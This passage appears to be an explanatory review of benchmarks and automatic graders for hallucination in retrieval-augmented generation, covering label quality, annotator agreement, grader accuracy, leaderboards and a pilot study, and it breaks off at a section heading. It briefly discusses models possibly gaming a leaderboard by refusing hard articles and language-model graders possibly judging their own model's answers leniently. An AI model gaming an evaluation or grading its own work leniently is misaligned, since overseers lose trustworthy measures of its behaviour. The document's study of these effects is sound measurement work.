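GaRAGe is the only one of the six in which people judged relevance at scale. Its "outdated" label covers a case that a faithfulness label misses. If passage 1 is out of date, the 30-day claim is still faithful to it, but GaRAGe's scoring would penalize an answer that relied on that passage.

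The source of a benchmark's wrong answers matters as much as the source of its labels. In HaluEval, an older benchmark, ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers on request. Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to catch unfaithful answers. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval but only 0.671 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. Errors that a model makes on request seem much easier to recognize than errors it makes while trying to answer.

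Natural errors are scarcer, so some benchmarks select for them. For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues kept questions where a large model's answer shared few words with the known correct answer, and about 35% of the final answers were unfaithful. FaithBench uses passages whose summaries existing graders had disagreed about. Because of this selection, neither benchmark can measure how common unsupported claims are in ordinary use.

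### How well GPT-4's labels match people's

Friel and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels against human labels on DelucionQA's test answers. The first three rows use the crowd workers' labels, and the last two use 40 examples that Friel and colleagues labeled themselves.

| Comparison | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of whole answers | 76% | 0.83 |
| The same, without answers containing a "Neither" sentence | 93% | 0.96 |
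| Faithfulness of sentences, without "Neither" | 95% | 0.97 |
| Which context sentences the answer used | 94% | 0.92 |
| Which context sentences were relevant | 78% | 0.76 |

The main text of the RAGBench paper gives the 93% without mentioning the removal, but the appendix gives both figures and the reason for the removal. DelucionQA treats an answer as unfaithful if it contains a sentence that the context neither supports nor contradicts. Friel and colleagues found that these "Neither" sentences were often filler, such as "Here are the steps:", or statements that the manual doesn't mention something. RAGBench's rules count both kinds as supported.

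One reason not to take the 76% at face value is that some of the disagreement came from the definitions. GPT-4 correctly passed "Here are the steps:" under the rules it was given. The crowd workers were also careful. When an expert relabeled 30 answers under DelucionQA's rules, the crowd's "Neither" labels matched the expert's with an F1 of 0.92.

But the remedy removed far more than filler, because "neither" is also the right label for an invented detail that the context doesn't mention. The jacket answer, for example, would have dropped out of the comparison because the passages neither support nor contradict its five-day refund.

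Sadat and colleagues' test set has 671 answers, 419 faithful and 252 unfaithful. A faithful answer can't contain a "Neither" sentence, so removing the answers that do should have left all 419 in place. Only 421 answers remained, so only about two of them could be unfaithful. A grader that passed everything would have agreed with people on more than 99% of these answers, compared with 93% for GPT-4. GPT-4's score therefore shows that it rarely fails a faithful answer, but gives almost no evidence about whether it catches unfaithful ones.

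Labeling every answer in the full test set faithful would match the human labels 62% of the time, so GPT-4's 76% is a real improvement. The agreement and F1 figures imply that GPT-4 passed roughly half of the 252 answers that people had labeled unfaithful. Some of those passes were correct under RAGBench's rules. Friel and colleagues don't report how many, though they could have found out by relabeling the "Neither" sentences under those rules, in only about 250 answers.

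There is even less evidence on relevance. The people who labeled the 40 examples had also designed the labeling scheme, and they followed the same instructions as GPT-4. Agreement was 78% under those conditions, so outsiders might agree less. All these comparisons come from one car manual, whereas RAGBench also covers medicine, law and finance.

Friel and colleagues ranked the simulated ARES systems by GPT-4's faithfulness labels, and Kendall's tau with the correct ranking was between 0.78 and 1.0 on the four datasets. The labels' averages can therefore separate better systems from worse ones, at least when the errors are planted, but a ranking can be right even if many individual labels are wrong.

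Later users can easily mistake RAGBench's GPT-4 labels for human ones. One of RAGBench's 12 parts is named after the original *DelucionQA* dataset, but Friel and colleagues retrieved new passages and generated new answers for it, and GPT-4 labeled them. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses RAGBench's version but describes its labels as human-annotated, which is true only of the original.

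### How the rules change the label

Human labels also depend on each benchmark's definitions. In one example from the TRIVIA+ instructions, the answer calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar, but the article mentions only "Docter". Although the job title is true, judges must label the sentence "Not mentioned", which makes the answer unfaithful. RAGTruth's annotators would also mark the job title as unsupported, but they can add the tag `implicit_true`, which lets users of the dataset decide whether to count it as an error. In FaithBench, it would probably count as "benign", and GPT-4, which labels RAGBench, might accept it as a well-known fact.

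Some annotation rules are less obvious. RAGTruth includes restaurant overviews that models wrote from database records with some empty fields. If the outdoor seating field is empty and the overview says the restaurant has none, the annotators mark the claim as unsupported, because the database normally records "False" or "No" when a restaurant lacks something. A grader without that instruction could reasonably read an empty field as "No".

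These choices can change a benchmark's ranking of models. In FaithBench, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained "unwanted" errors, the fourth-lowest rate among the ten models. When Bao and colleagues also counted "questionable" and "benign" additions, the rate was 84% and Claude fell to joint seventh, while Gemini 1.5 Flash moved up from fifth to joint second. About a fifth of Claude's summaries contained nothing worse than a benign addition, such as a true fact from outside the passage.

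A grader's score on FaithBench also depends on how researchers convert the benchmark's labels to faithful or unfaithful. Bao and colleagues take the worst label that any annotator gave, then count "benign" as faithful and "questionable" as unfaithful. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses the worst label that most annotators gave and leaves out summaries rated "benign" or "questionable". This rule excludes 151 of the 750 summaries in its version, and those are probably among the hardest to judge.

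### How often human judges agree

RAGTruth's two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a text contained an unsupported span, but only 78.8% of the time on the spans themselves. About 43% of the texts contained such a span. If each annotator flagged that share, they would agree 51% of the time by chance, so 91.8% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.83.

Reported agreement is lower for other benchmarks. It was measured with Krippendorff's alpha or Fleiss' kappa, which extend the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two judges. Alpha was 0.55 for DelucionQA's sentences, but Sadat and colleagues point out that 77% of those sentences were labelled "Supported", which raises chance agreement and lowers alpha. Fleiss' kappa was 0.46 for TRIVIA+.

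FaithBench's annotators agreed less when the categories between faithful and "unwanted" were included. Alpha was 0.748 for summaries that were either clearly faithful or clearly "unwanted". It fell to 0.679 when Bao and colleagues added the "benign" summaries to the faithful group, and to 0.58 when they included "questionable" as a third group. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since "questionable" means that the label may depend on whom you ask. But the annotators also disagreed about which cases were questionable, so the category doesn't cleanly separate the disputed cases from the clear ones.

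Those figures measure agreement after discussion. The annotators first worked alone, and agreement in that round was sometimes as low as 0, no better than chance. They then discussed their labels and were encouraged to keep any they felt confident about. The discussion probably corrected many oversights, but the final alpha overstates how well two people working alone would agree.

For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues used repeated votes instead. In the first round, two people labeled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more voted, and then another two if there was still no clear majority. Chen and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate each person's error rate from the pattern of disagreements and dropped several weak performers. Three of the remaining people labeled each sentence in the rest of the data.

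The votes were necessary because a single trained annotator was right only about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If three annotators are each right 77% of the time and make independent mistakes on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 87% of the time. The final TRIVIA+ labels may be better than that, since the weakest annotators were no longer taking part, but some errors almost certainly remain.

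Combining the sentence labels into one label for the whole answer adds another source of error. TRIVIA+, like RAGBench, fails an answer if any sentence in it fails, so one mistaken "Not mentioned" label fails a sound answer. This is more likely with long answers because annotators have more sentences to label.

### Do labels for whole texts follow from the sentences?

A judge who gives one verdict on a whole text may not apply the strict rule at all. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suggest that people often pass a text if most of its sentences are supported. To test this, they had five open language models judge each sentence separately as supported (1) or unsupported (0). They then combined the scores *s* for the text's *M* sentences in two ways:

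$$\text{strict} = \min_i s_i \qquad \text{average} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i$$

If one of three sentences is unsupported, the strict score is 0 and the average is 0.67. If people apply the strict rule and the model makes no mistakes, the human label will always equal the strict score. A better match with the average would therefore suggest that people are more lenient than the strict rule.

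But models make mistakes, and a single false alarm reduces the strict score to 0 while barely changing the average. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes the test could tolerate on each benchmark, then labeled 492 sentences themselves to estimate the models' error rates.

They also looked for texts labeled "faithful" in which all five models flagged a sentence, and checked a sample of those sentences by hand. The correlations below are for the largest model, Qwen3-32B.

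| Benchmark | Correlation with strict score | Correlation with average | Models favoring the average | "Faithful" texts with a sentence flagged by all five | Flagged sentences confirmed as unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

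The hand check provides good evidence that some "faithful" labels are wrong. In one of the confirmed errors, from RAGTruth, a text claims that a Skype username can reveal someone's IP address, although the passages never connect the two.

The evidence that people overlook unsupported text is weaker. HaluEval gives the clearest result, but its labels don't come from human judges. They record only whether a summary was the original or one that ChatGPT deliberately made wrong. So it shows that some supposedly faithful summaries contain unsupported text, but not that people overlooked it.

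In AggreFact-Other, more than half of the sentences that Zhang and colleagues sampled were fragments or otherwise impossible to judge. Without them, only 4% of the texts contained both supported and unsupported sentences, and only such texts can distinguish the two rules. For two of the five models, the labels correlated best with a third rule, which passes a text if any sentence is supported. This seems more likely to be because the models wrongly flagged fragments as unsupported than because annotators followed that rule.

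The models' error rates are also uncertain. All the estimates were low enough for the test to work, but eight of the ten confidence intervals on the two AggreFact benchmarks extend above the limit. Even a clear result wouldn't prove that people average. An annotator who tries to apply the strict rule but misses some errors would produce a similar pattern, because they have three chances to notice an error in a text that contains three.

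A follow-up experiment avoids the problems with HaluEval and the fragments. Zhang and colleagues took sentences from the summary benchmarks TofuEval and MSumBench that people had labeled individually, and split each into smaller claims. The average score matched the human labels better than the strict score did for all five models on both benchmarks. A hand check of 20 sentences labeled "faithful" in which all five models had flagged a claim confirmed nine errors. One sentence named Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. Another reported unanimous support for a resolution when the source said only that "the ayes have it".

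Most RAG benchmarks ask annotators to label sentences or spans, then derive the answer's label from those. This prevents annotators from averaging across sentences, but they can still miss a wrong number in an otherwise accurate sentence.

### How label errors change a grader's score

Chen and colleagues measured the effect on TRIVIA+ by scoring the same graders against three sets of labels: the human labels, a language model's labels, which matched the human labels on 74.9% of answers, and the human labels with 15% flipped at random. The table gives the F1 for catching unfaithful answers.

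| Grader | Human labels | Model's labels | 15% flipped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 0.694 | Not applicable | 0.609 |
| The same, with three examples in the prompt | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.613 |
| The same, with an optimized prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.607 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers from Claude | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.611 |
| Mistral 7B, trained for the task | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.620 |

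The plain prompt did as well against the human labels as anything more elaborate. All the graders scored lower on contexts over 5,000 characters than on those under 1,000, partly because unfaithful answers made up only 28% of the long-context group, compared with 40% of the short-context group, and F1 falls when the class it counts becomes rarer. That difference alone could account for the plain prompt's whole drop, from 0.712 to 0.621. The trained Mistral model fell much further, from 0.725 to 0.504, so it does seem to perform worse on long contexts.

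Random label errors make every grader look worse. If a grader's true accuracy is *a*, a fraction *e* of the labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

The formula's second term counts the cases where a wrong grade matches a wrong label. With 15% of the labels wrong, a perfect grader scores only 85%. The plain prompt's accuracy against the human labels was 74.9%, so the formula predicts 67.4% after the random flips. Chen and colleagues measured 66.4%. Label errors also shrink the gaps between graders, so at this error rate a true ten-point lead appears as seven points.

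Labels from a language model had the opposite effect. The prompt with three examples scored 0.929 against them, far above its F1 of 0.692 against the human labels. The labeling model had used the same instructions as the plain prompt, so the grader was compared with something close to itself, and the mistakes they shared counted as correct.

RAGBench carries the same risk for any grader that resembles GPT-4 or learned from its labels, including RAGBench's own DeBERTa. A grader that exactly reproduced the crowd's labels on DelucionQA's test answers would agree with GPT-4's labels only 76% of the time. A grader that agreed with GPT-4's labels 90% of the time would score much higher, but it would have to differ from the crowd's labels on at least 14% of the answers.

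Mistakes in training labels did less damage in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The Mistral model's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on the kind of error. Chen and colleagues warn in their introduction that realistic errors do more harm than random ones, but these results show no clear difference.

The limit is most severe where unfaithful answers are rare. In RAGBench's legal and financial datasets, GPT-4 labeled only about 1% of answers as unsupported. If GPT-4 flagged 10 answers in 1,000, five of them wrongly, and missed five other unsupported answers, a perfect grader would agree with 99% of the labels, but its F1 for catching unsupported answers would be only 0.5.

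## How accurate are automatic graders, and does the choice of grader change the result?

Friel and colleagues compared four graders on RAGBench in 2024, using GPT-4's labels as the reference. They tested GPT-3.5 with the prompt GPT-4 had used to make the labels; Ragas, also running on GPT-3.5; TruLens, another tool that prompts a language model; and their own DeBERTa model, trained on RAGBench. The table gives each grader's AUROC for detecting unfaithful answers across the 12 datasets.

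| Grader | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with the labeling prompt | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Ragas | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| TruLens | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| DeBERTa, trained on RAGBench | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

On average, the prompted graders were only slightly better than chance. DeBERTa, with only 400 million parameters, scored highest on every dataset except DelucionQA, where Ragas scored 0.70 and DeBERTa 0.64.

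But the test favored DeBERTa, which had been trained on about 78,000 examples labeled by GPT-4. The test measured how well it predicted more of GPT-4's labels, on answers from the same 12 sources. Ragas and TruLens had no such training, and they also used their own definitions of faithfulness. Different definitions don't explain GPT-3.5's poor result, since it used the same instructions as GPT-4 and still did worst on average.

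The scoring method may have widened the gap between GPT-3.5 and DeBERTa. GPT-3.5 was prompted for a true-or-false verdict on the whole answer. If that verdict was its score, its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. DeBERTa returns probabilities, so correctly ranking one passed answer above another could also raise its AUROC.

Some of the individual scores are also unreliable. The legal dataset has 508 test answers, and only about 1% of RAGBench's legal answers contain unsupported material, so TruLens's worse-than-chance score of 0.40 on that dataset is probably based on about five unfaithful answers.

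### Graders against human labels

Tamber and colleagues ran a fairer comparison in 2025, testing graders on four sets of summaries that people had labeled: AggreFact, which contains the output of older summarizers; RAGTruth's news summaries; TofuEval's meeting summaries; and FaithBench. Some graders read each summary whole, and others checked claims that Llama 3.3 70B had extracted from it. The table gives balanced accuracy, in percent, for a few of the graders.

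| Grader | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted to reason first | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini, with the FACTS Grounding prompt | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, trained, 7 billion parameters | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| HHEM-2.1, trained, on claims | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
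| HHEM-2.1, trained, on whole summaries | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |

Here the best prompted model beat the best trained one by only about four points. Training on similar data didn't guarantee a good score. HHEM-2.1's training data included RAGTruth's training set, but it scored well below GPT-4o on RAGTruth's summaries.

All the graders had low accuracy on FaithBench, partly because it uses passages on which earlier graders disagreed. HHEM-2.1 and GPT-4o were among those earlier graders, so their accuracy is lower here than it would be on ordinary text. o3-mini was not used to select the passages and had the highest balanced accuracy on FaithBench, but that was only 68.8%.

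The model that graded best also depended on the method. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 67.8% when it checked separate claims with the Ragas prompt, but only about 58% when it judged whole summaries with either of two other prompts. GPT-4o scored higher on whole summaries (around 77%) than on claims (73.0%). Checking separate claims doesn't help every small model as much as it helped Llama, since Qwen 2.5 7B did about as well on whole summaries with the better of the two prompts.

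### Showing the grader answers that people have labeled

FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues introduced in the same paper, gives the grader more information. FaithBench contains ten models' summaries of each article. To grade one summary, FaithJudge puts the other nine into the prompt with the annotators' marks, which show the faulty words, the relevant part of the article and the label.

For the jacket question, the grader's input would include nine other chatbots' answers. If two of them had also promised a refund within five days, and people had marked that promise as unsupported, this would be strong evidence that the same promise in the tenth answer is unsupported.

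With o3-mini as the grader, the examples raised balanced accuracy on FaithBench from 68.8% to 84.0%. FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that people had labeled "unwanted" and accepted 176 of the 203 they had labeled faithful. With the same method, GPT-4o reached 79.5% and Llama 3.1 8B only 60.8%, so the examples are of limited use to a weak model. When Tamber and colleagues gave the grader more examples, it caught more unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged only slightly more faithful ones.

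The 84.0% figure excludes the 151 "benign" and "questionable" summaries. When Tamber and colleagues counted those as unfaithful, on the part of FaithBench that they use to rank models, FaithJudge scored 77.6% and the FACTS Grounding prompt scored 65.2%. Both scores are lower than when those summaries are excluded, but FaithJudge's lead is about the same.

RAGTruth better shows how much FaithJudge helps on ordinary material. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, the closest of these tests to a chatbot's work, FaithJudge's labeled examples raised balanced accuracy from 81.6% to 85.4%. On business overviews written from database records, they raised it from 75.1% to 85.1%.

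Tamber and colleagues also had several models vote. On FaithBench, a four-model vote that included o3-mini scored 80.2%, lower than o3-mini alone. A different group of three did better than any of its members on RAGTruth's summaries but worse than o3-mini on RAGTruth's questions. Voting can cancel out mistakes that only one grader makes, but it can also let weaker graders outvote the best one.

FaithJudge's main limitation is that people must first label several answers based on the same source text. This is practical for a leaderboard, which reuses a fixed set of texts for every new model, but a shop can't have people label answers for every question its customers type.

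### Results since 2025

Researchers often compare graders on LLM-AggreFact, which pools several datasets of statements paired with documents. The grader decides whether each document supports its statement. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* announced Bespoke-MiniCheck as its new leader, ahead of competitors that included Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Small trained graders stayed competitive after that. In December 2025 FaithLens, the trained grader that also writes explanations, averaged 86.4 on LLM-AggreFact combined with another fact-checking set, HoVer. *Faithfulness Hallucination Detection on LLM-AggreFact & HoVer Refined*, a table on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, also lists the standard deviation of each grader's scores. It was 4.6 points for FaithLens and 12 for the least consistent grader, which averaged 75.6. That grader would score much lower than its average on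 documents like those in its worst dataset.

Results on single datasets can look quite different from the averages. Wizwand's *Binary Fact-checking on MediaSum* gives macro F1 scores from January 2026 on one set of statements, drawn from summaries of broadcast interviews:

| Grader | Kind | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 85.4 |
| o3 | Prompted | 82.9 |
| InFi-Checker-Qwen | Trained | 80.4 |
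| GPT-5 | Prompted | 80.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 75.9 |
| AlignScore-large | Trained | 75.8 |
| MiniCheck | Trained | 74.3 |

GPT-5 scored five points lower here than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although it is newer and stronger at most tasks. AlignScore-large, which has 355 million parameters, tied with GPT-4.1, but in Tamber and colleagues' comparison it had averaged only 58% to 65% balanced accuracy, far behind GPT-4o. A developer can't safely choose a grader by its general reputation or by its rank on a different set of documents.

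A single score can also hide what kind of mistakes a grader makes. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* lists results from March 2026 on a later version of RAGTruth:

| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 84.5 | 71.8 | 77.6 |
| Vectara | 100 | 26.9 | 42.4 |
| Lettuce | 92.1 | 23.3 | 37.1 |
| MetaQA | 94.1 | 21.6 | 35.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 84.3 | 14.3 | 24.4 |

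Vectara's grader flagged no faithful answers, so its precision was 100%, but it caught only 26.9% of the unfaithful ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore (100 + 26.9)/2, or about 63%, close to the 64.4% that HHEM-2.1 scored on RAGTruth's summaries in 2025. Such a grader might suit a team that wants to block only answers that are certainly bad, but it would be a poor choice for estimating how many answers are bad.

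### Vectara's leaderboards

That matters because Vectara uses HHEM for this kind of estimate. For its first leaderboard, in 2023, Vectara had models summarize short articles (median length about 217 words) from sources such as the BBC, CNN and Wikipedia, and reported the share of summaries that HHEM flagged. The leaderboard eventually covered more than 130 models. The best models' scores were bunched closely, so Vectara launched a harder version shortly after Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

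The new version of Vectara's hallucination leaderboard has more than 7,700 articles instead of 1,000. The articles cover fields such as law, medicine and finance, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens. Each model must summarize each article in at most a fifth of its length, using only information in the article. A commercial version of HHEM then grades the summary, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals don't count against a model, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarized to stop models from gaining by refusing the hard ones.

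At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model, had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the ranking is mainly interesting for its odd order. Reasoning models may add more of their own inferences when they summarize. HHEM may also wrongly flag the way they phrase things. The launch results can't separate these explanations because no human judge checked a sample of the flagged summaries.

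The same doubt applies to Vectara's finding that models hallucinate more on long articles, because long articles are harder to summarize and their summaries are harder to grade. The articles are private, which stops developers from training on them but also keeps outsiders from checking the grades.

There is one check of the older leaderboard against people. Tamber and colleagues ranked FaithBench's ten models by how many of their summaries had any human-marked problem, including "benign" and "questionable" ones. The HHEM leaderboard put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order, while FaithJudge reversed only 6. If there were no ties, Kendall's tau with the human ranking was

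$$1 - \frac{2 \times 16}{45} \approx 0.29 \quad \text{for HHEM, and} \quad 1 - \frac{2 \times 6}{45} \approx 0.73 \quad \text{for FaithJudge.}$$

FaithJudge had an advantage because its prompt contained human labels for the same articles. Still, a tau of 0.29 is low for a tool meant to rank models.

Vectara runs a second leaderboard based on FaithJudge. It combines FaithBench with RAGTruth's three tasks, totaling 511 responses per model. In the 2025 paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest hallucination rate among 12 listed models, at 7.6%. GPT-3.5's rate was slightly lower than GPT-4o's (14.9% versus 15.9%), a difference of only five responses. Tamber and colleagues note that FaithJudge tends to flag too few summaries.

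### Similar accuracy, different error rates

Tamber and colleagues repeated part of this ranking with three different models as the FaithJudge grader. The table shows how many responses out of 511 each grader flagged.

| Model that wrote the responses | o3-mini as grader | Gemini 2.0 Flash as grader | Llama 4 Maverick as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
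| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

The hallucination rate of o3-mini was 6%, 13% or 18%, depending on which of three graders was used, even though the graders were about equally accurate. On RAGTruth's questions, for example, their balanced accuracy was 85.4%, 84.2% and 81.2%.

This can happen because balanced accuracy doesn't show how a grader divides its mistakes between misses and false alarms. Suppose a cautious grader catches 75% of unfaithful answers and wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones, while a strict grader catches 95% and wrongly flags 25%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 85%. If 10% of a system's answers are unfaithful, the graders will report

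$$0.75 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 12\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.90 = 32\%.$$

So a hallucination rate means little without the name of the grader, and rates from different graders aren't comparable.

Comparisons between systems are safer, because Collot and colleagues showed that a grader's mistakes shrink the gap between systems without changing their order. All three graders in the table, including Llama 4 Maverick, ranked Llama 4 Maverick last. They disagreed only about the two closest models, which Gemini 2.0 Flash separated by two responses.

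This reasoning assumes that a grader makes the same kinds of mistakes, at the same rates, on every system's answers. That assumption would be false for a grader that is lenient toward its own model's writing.

### Are graders lenient toward their own model?

In the table above, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini each ranked the other ahead of itself, though Gemini's margin was small. Neither ranking looks like favoritism, but raw counts aren't enough to tell, since a model might flag few of its own answers because it is lenient or because the answers are good.

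Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, separated the two by comparing graders on identical answers. They took 300 questions with passages from GaRAGe and planted an error in each:

1. A language model picked one claim on which the answer depended and rewrote every passage that contained it. For a question about the basketball player Caitlin Clark, a 48% rise in league attendance became 35%.
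2. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered the question from the altered passages.
3. The same three models graded every answer against the original passages, without knowing what had changed.

An answer that gives the figure as 35% is faithful to the passages its generator received but contradicts the passages the grader receives, so the grader should flag it regardless of who wrote it.

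Let a verdict *v* be 1 if the grader flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Selvam and Ghosh subtract the average of the other two graders' verdicts from the verdict of the generator's own model:

$$d = v_{\text{own}} - \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2}$$

A negative average means that models flag their own answers less often than other models flag the same answers. Averaging over all three generators mostly removes differences in strictness, because each model serves both as the own-model grader and as a comparison. A result for a single generator can still reflect how strict the grader is. Gemini caught planted errors in its own answers 6.0 percentage points more often than the other two graders did, but it was also the best at catching them in GPT's and Grok's answers.

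On the 275 questions whose alterations passed every quality check, the results were:

| Answers | Own model's flagging rate minus the others' | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the planted claim | −0.5 points | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| Avoided the planted claim | −4.3 points | −6.6 to −2.0 |
| All | −2.2 points | −3.8 to −0.6 |

In the first row, the graders caught planted errors about equally well whether or not they had written the answer. When they flagged an answer, they cited an altered passage at least 94% of the time.

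The second row is harder to interpret because an answer can avoid the planted claim and still contain another error, so flagging it isn't always a false alarm. The row therefore may not mean that a grader raises fewer false alarms about its own model's answers, as it appears to show. For example, one answer about accounting rules avoided the planted claim but credited the US Securities and Exchange Commission with a change that the passages attributed to another body, and Grok correctly flagged it.

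One person reviewed 25 flags on answers labeled as avoiding the planted claim. Of these, 22 pointed to real errors, two were on mislabeled answers (for example, ones that had repeated the claim), and one was unclear. Selvam and Ghosh conclude that the 4.3-point gap arises because their labels track only the planted claim, while the graders were asked to find any error, and that it isn't evidence of leniency.

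That conclusion seems too strong. The mismatch explains why the flags weren't false alarms, but not why a generator's own model raised fewer of them. If most of the flags were right, the own-model grader may have been lenient, missing real errors that the others caught. The reviewer also checked 31 unflagged answers and found no missed errors, but Selvam and Ghosh estimate that this sample can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 10%.

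Leniency could plausibly appear only in the second row because the errors there came from the generators themselves, and a grader from the same model may share the mistaken belief behind them. The planted errors came from altered passages, so no model had a prior reason to believe them. *Eval-Pair Matrix* can't test this explanation because it didn't have people label every answer for every kind of error. It also used only one version of each company's model. Even if the whole gap is leniency, it is small compared with the threefold differences between graders in Tamber and colleagues' table.

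### A lead that disappeared with a new grader

Mohammadi's November 2026 pilot shows how much a close comparison can depend on the grader. He wrote five three-part questions on subjects such as visas and university admissions, and paired each with six sets of reference material that covered different parts of the question, for a total of 30 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each answered every case five times. A good response answers the covered parts from the material and makes no claims about the rest.

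Mohammadi wrote a grader for this task, which gives each part its own verdict and accepts "I don't know" when the material has a gap. It matched his labels on 19 of the 20 responses, compared with 15 for Ragas on the same set. Both graders ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the difference came from the method. But the sample was tiny, and Mohammadi had written both the grader's rules and the labels.

The grader also did much worse when it had to choose the exact verdict for each part, matching his labels on only 20 of 30 parts in the final round. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model given the same instructions, matched 22. Most of the disagreements were about whether an answer had slightly overstated the material.

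Mohammadi then had both graders score all the responses. The table shows the share of parts each model handled correctly, first without instructions on how to use the material and then with an instruction to answer only from it.

| Responses | Haiku 4.5 as grader | Sonnet 5.5 as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no instruction | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no instruction | 0.44 | 0.32 |
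| Claude Haiku 4.5, with instruction | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Without the instruction, Claude Haiku led Llama by 0.10 when Haiku was the grader (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.19). Haiku no longer led when Sonnet was the grader, with a difference of −0.02 (interval −0.11 to 0.08).

Haiku may have been lenient toward its own answers. Among the parts that the material covered, it found an added unsupported claim in 25% of its own answers and 26% of Llama's, while Sonnet found one in 56% of Haiku's and 41% of Llama's. So Haiku missed more in its own answers, but it also missed many in Llama's. Mohammadi points out that Haiku and Llama write differently, and that Haiku's additions may be harder to spot. Sonnet is also from the same company as Haiku, and he didn't try a grader from another company.

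The instruction had a much larger effect, which appeared with both graders. The instruction cut the share of uncovered parts on which Claude Haiku made an unsupported claim from 71% to 0% by Haiku's grades and from 85% to 2% by Sonnet's.

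## Where do automatic graders and human judges disagree?

Mohammadi's pilot showed that changing the grader can erase a lead, so an obvious check is to compare graders with people. For TREC's 2024 RAG track, Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with NIST-trained judges on 45 systems' answers across 36 topics. GPT-4o and the judges each labeled whether the first passage cited by a sentence gave it full, partial or no support. The judges labeled 6,742 sentence-passage pairs on 22 topics without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and 4,165 pairs on the other 14 topics with those labels visible.

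### How often the labels matched

When people labeled pairs from scratch, they chose the same label as GPT-4o on 56% of them. The table gives each combination of human and GPT-4o labels as a percentage of all these pairs. Thakur and colleagues discuss only some combinations, but the rest can be calculated from their totals.

| | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
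| Human: none | 13.7 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 34.7 |
| Human: partial | 2.8 | 11.9 | 9.8 | 24.5 |
| Human: full | 1.5 | 8.9 | 30.4 | 40.8 |
| Total | 18.0 | 35.9 | 46.1 | 100 |

GPT-4o gave a higher label than people did on 31% of pairs and a lower one on 13%. They differed most on "no support", which people chose for 35% of pairs and GPT-4o for only 18%. Most disagreements were one step apart, and only 7% of pairs got "full support" from one side and "no support" from the other.

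Thakur and colleagues don't report Cohen's kappa for the full set, but their totals are enough to calculate it. Two judges who picked labels at random, at the rates in the table, would agree on about 34% of pairs:

$$0.408 \times 0.461 + 0.245 \times 0.359 + 0.347 \times 0.180 \approx 0.339$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.560 - 0.339}{1 - 0.339} \approx 0.33$$

People who could see GPT-4o's label agreed with it on 72% of pairs. The same calculation then gives a kappa of about 0.57.

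It is hard to say how bad 0.33 is, because only one NIST judge labeled each pair, so agreement between judges wasn't measured. TRIVIA+ annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 among themselves on a similar task, so agreement between NIST judges may also be well below 1.

### Why the rankings still matched

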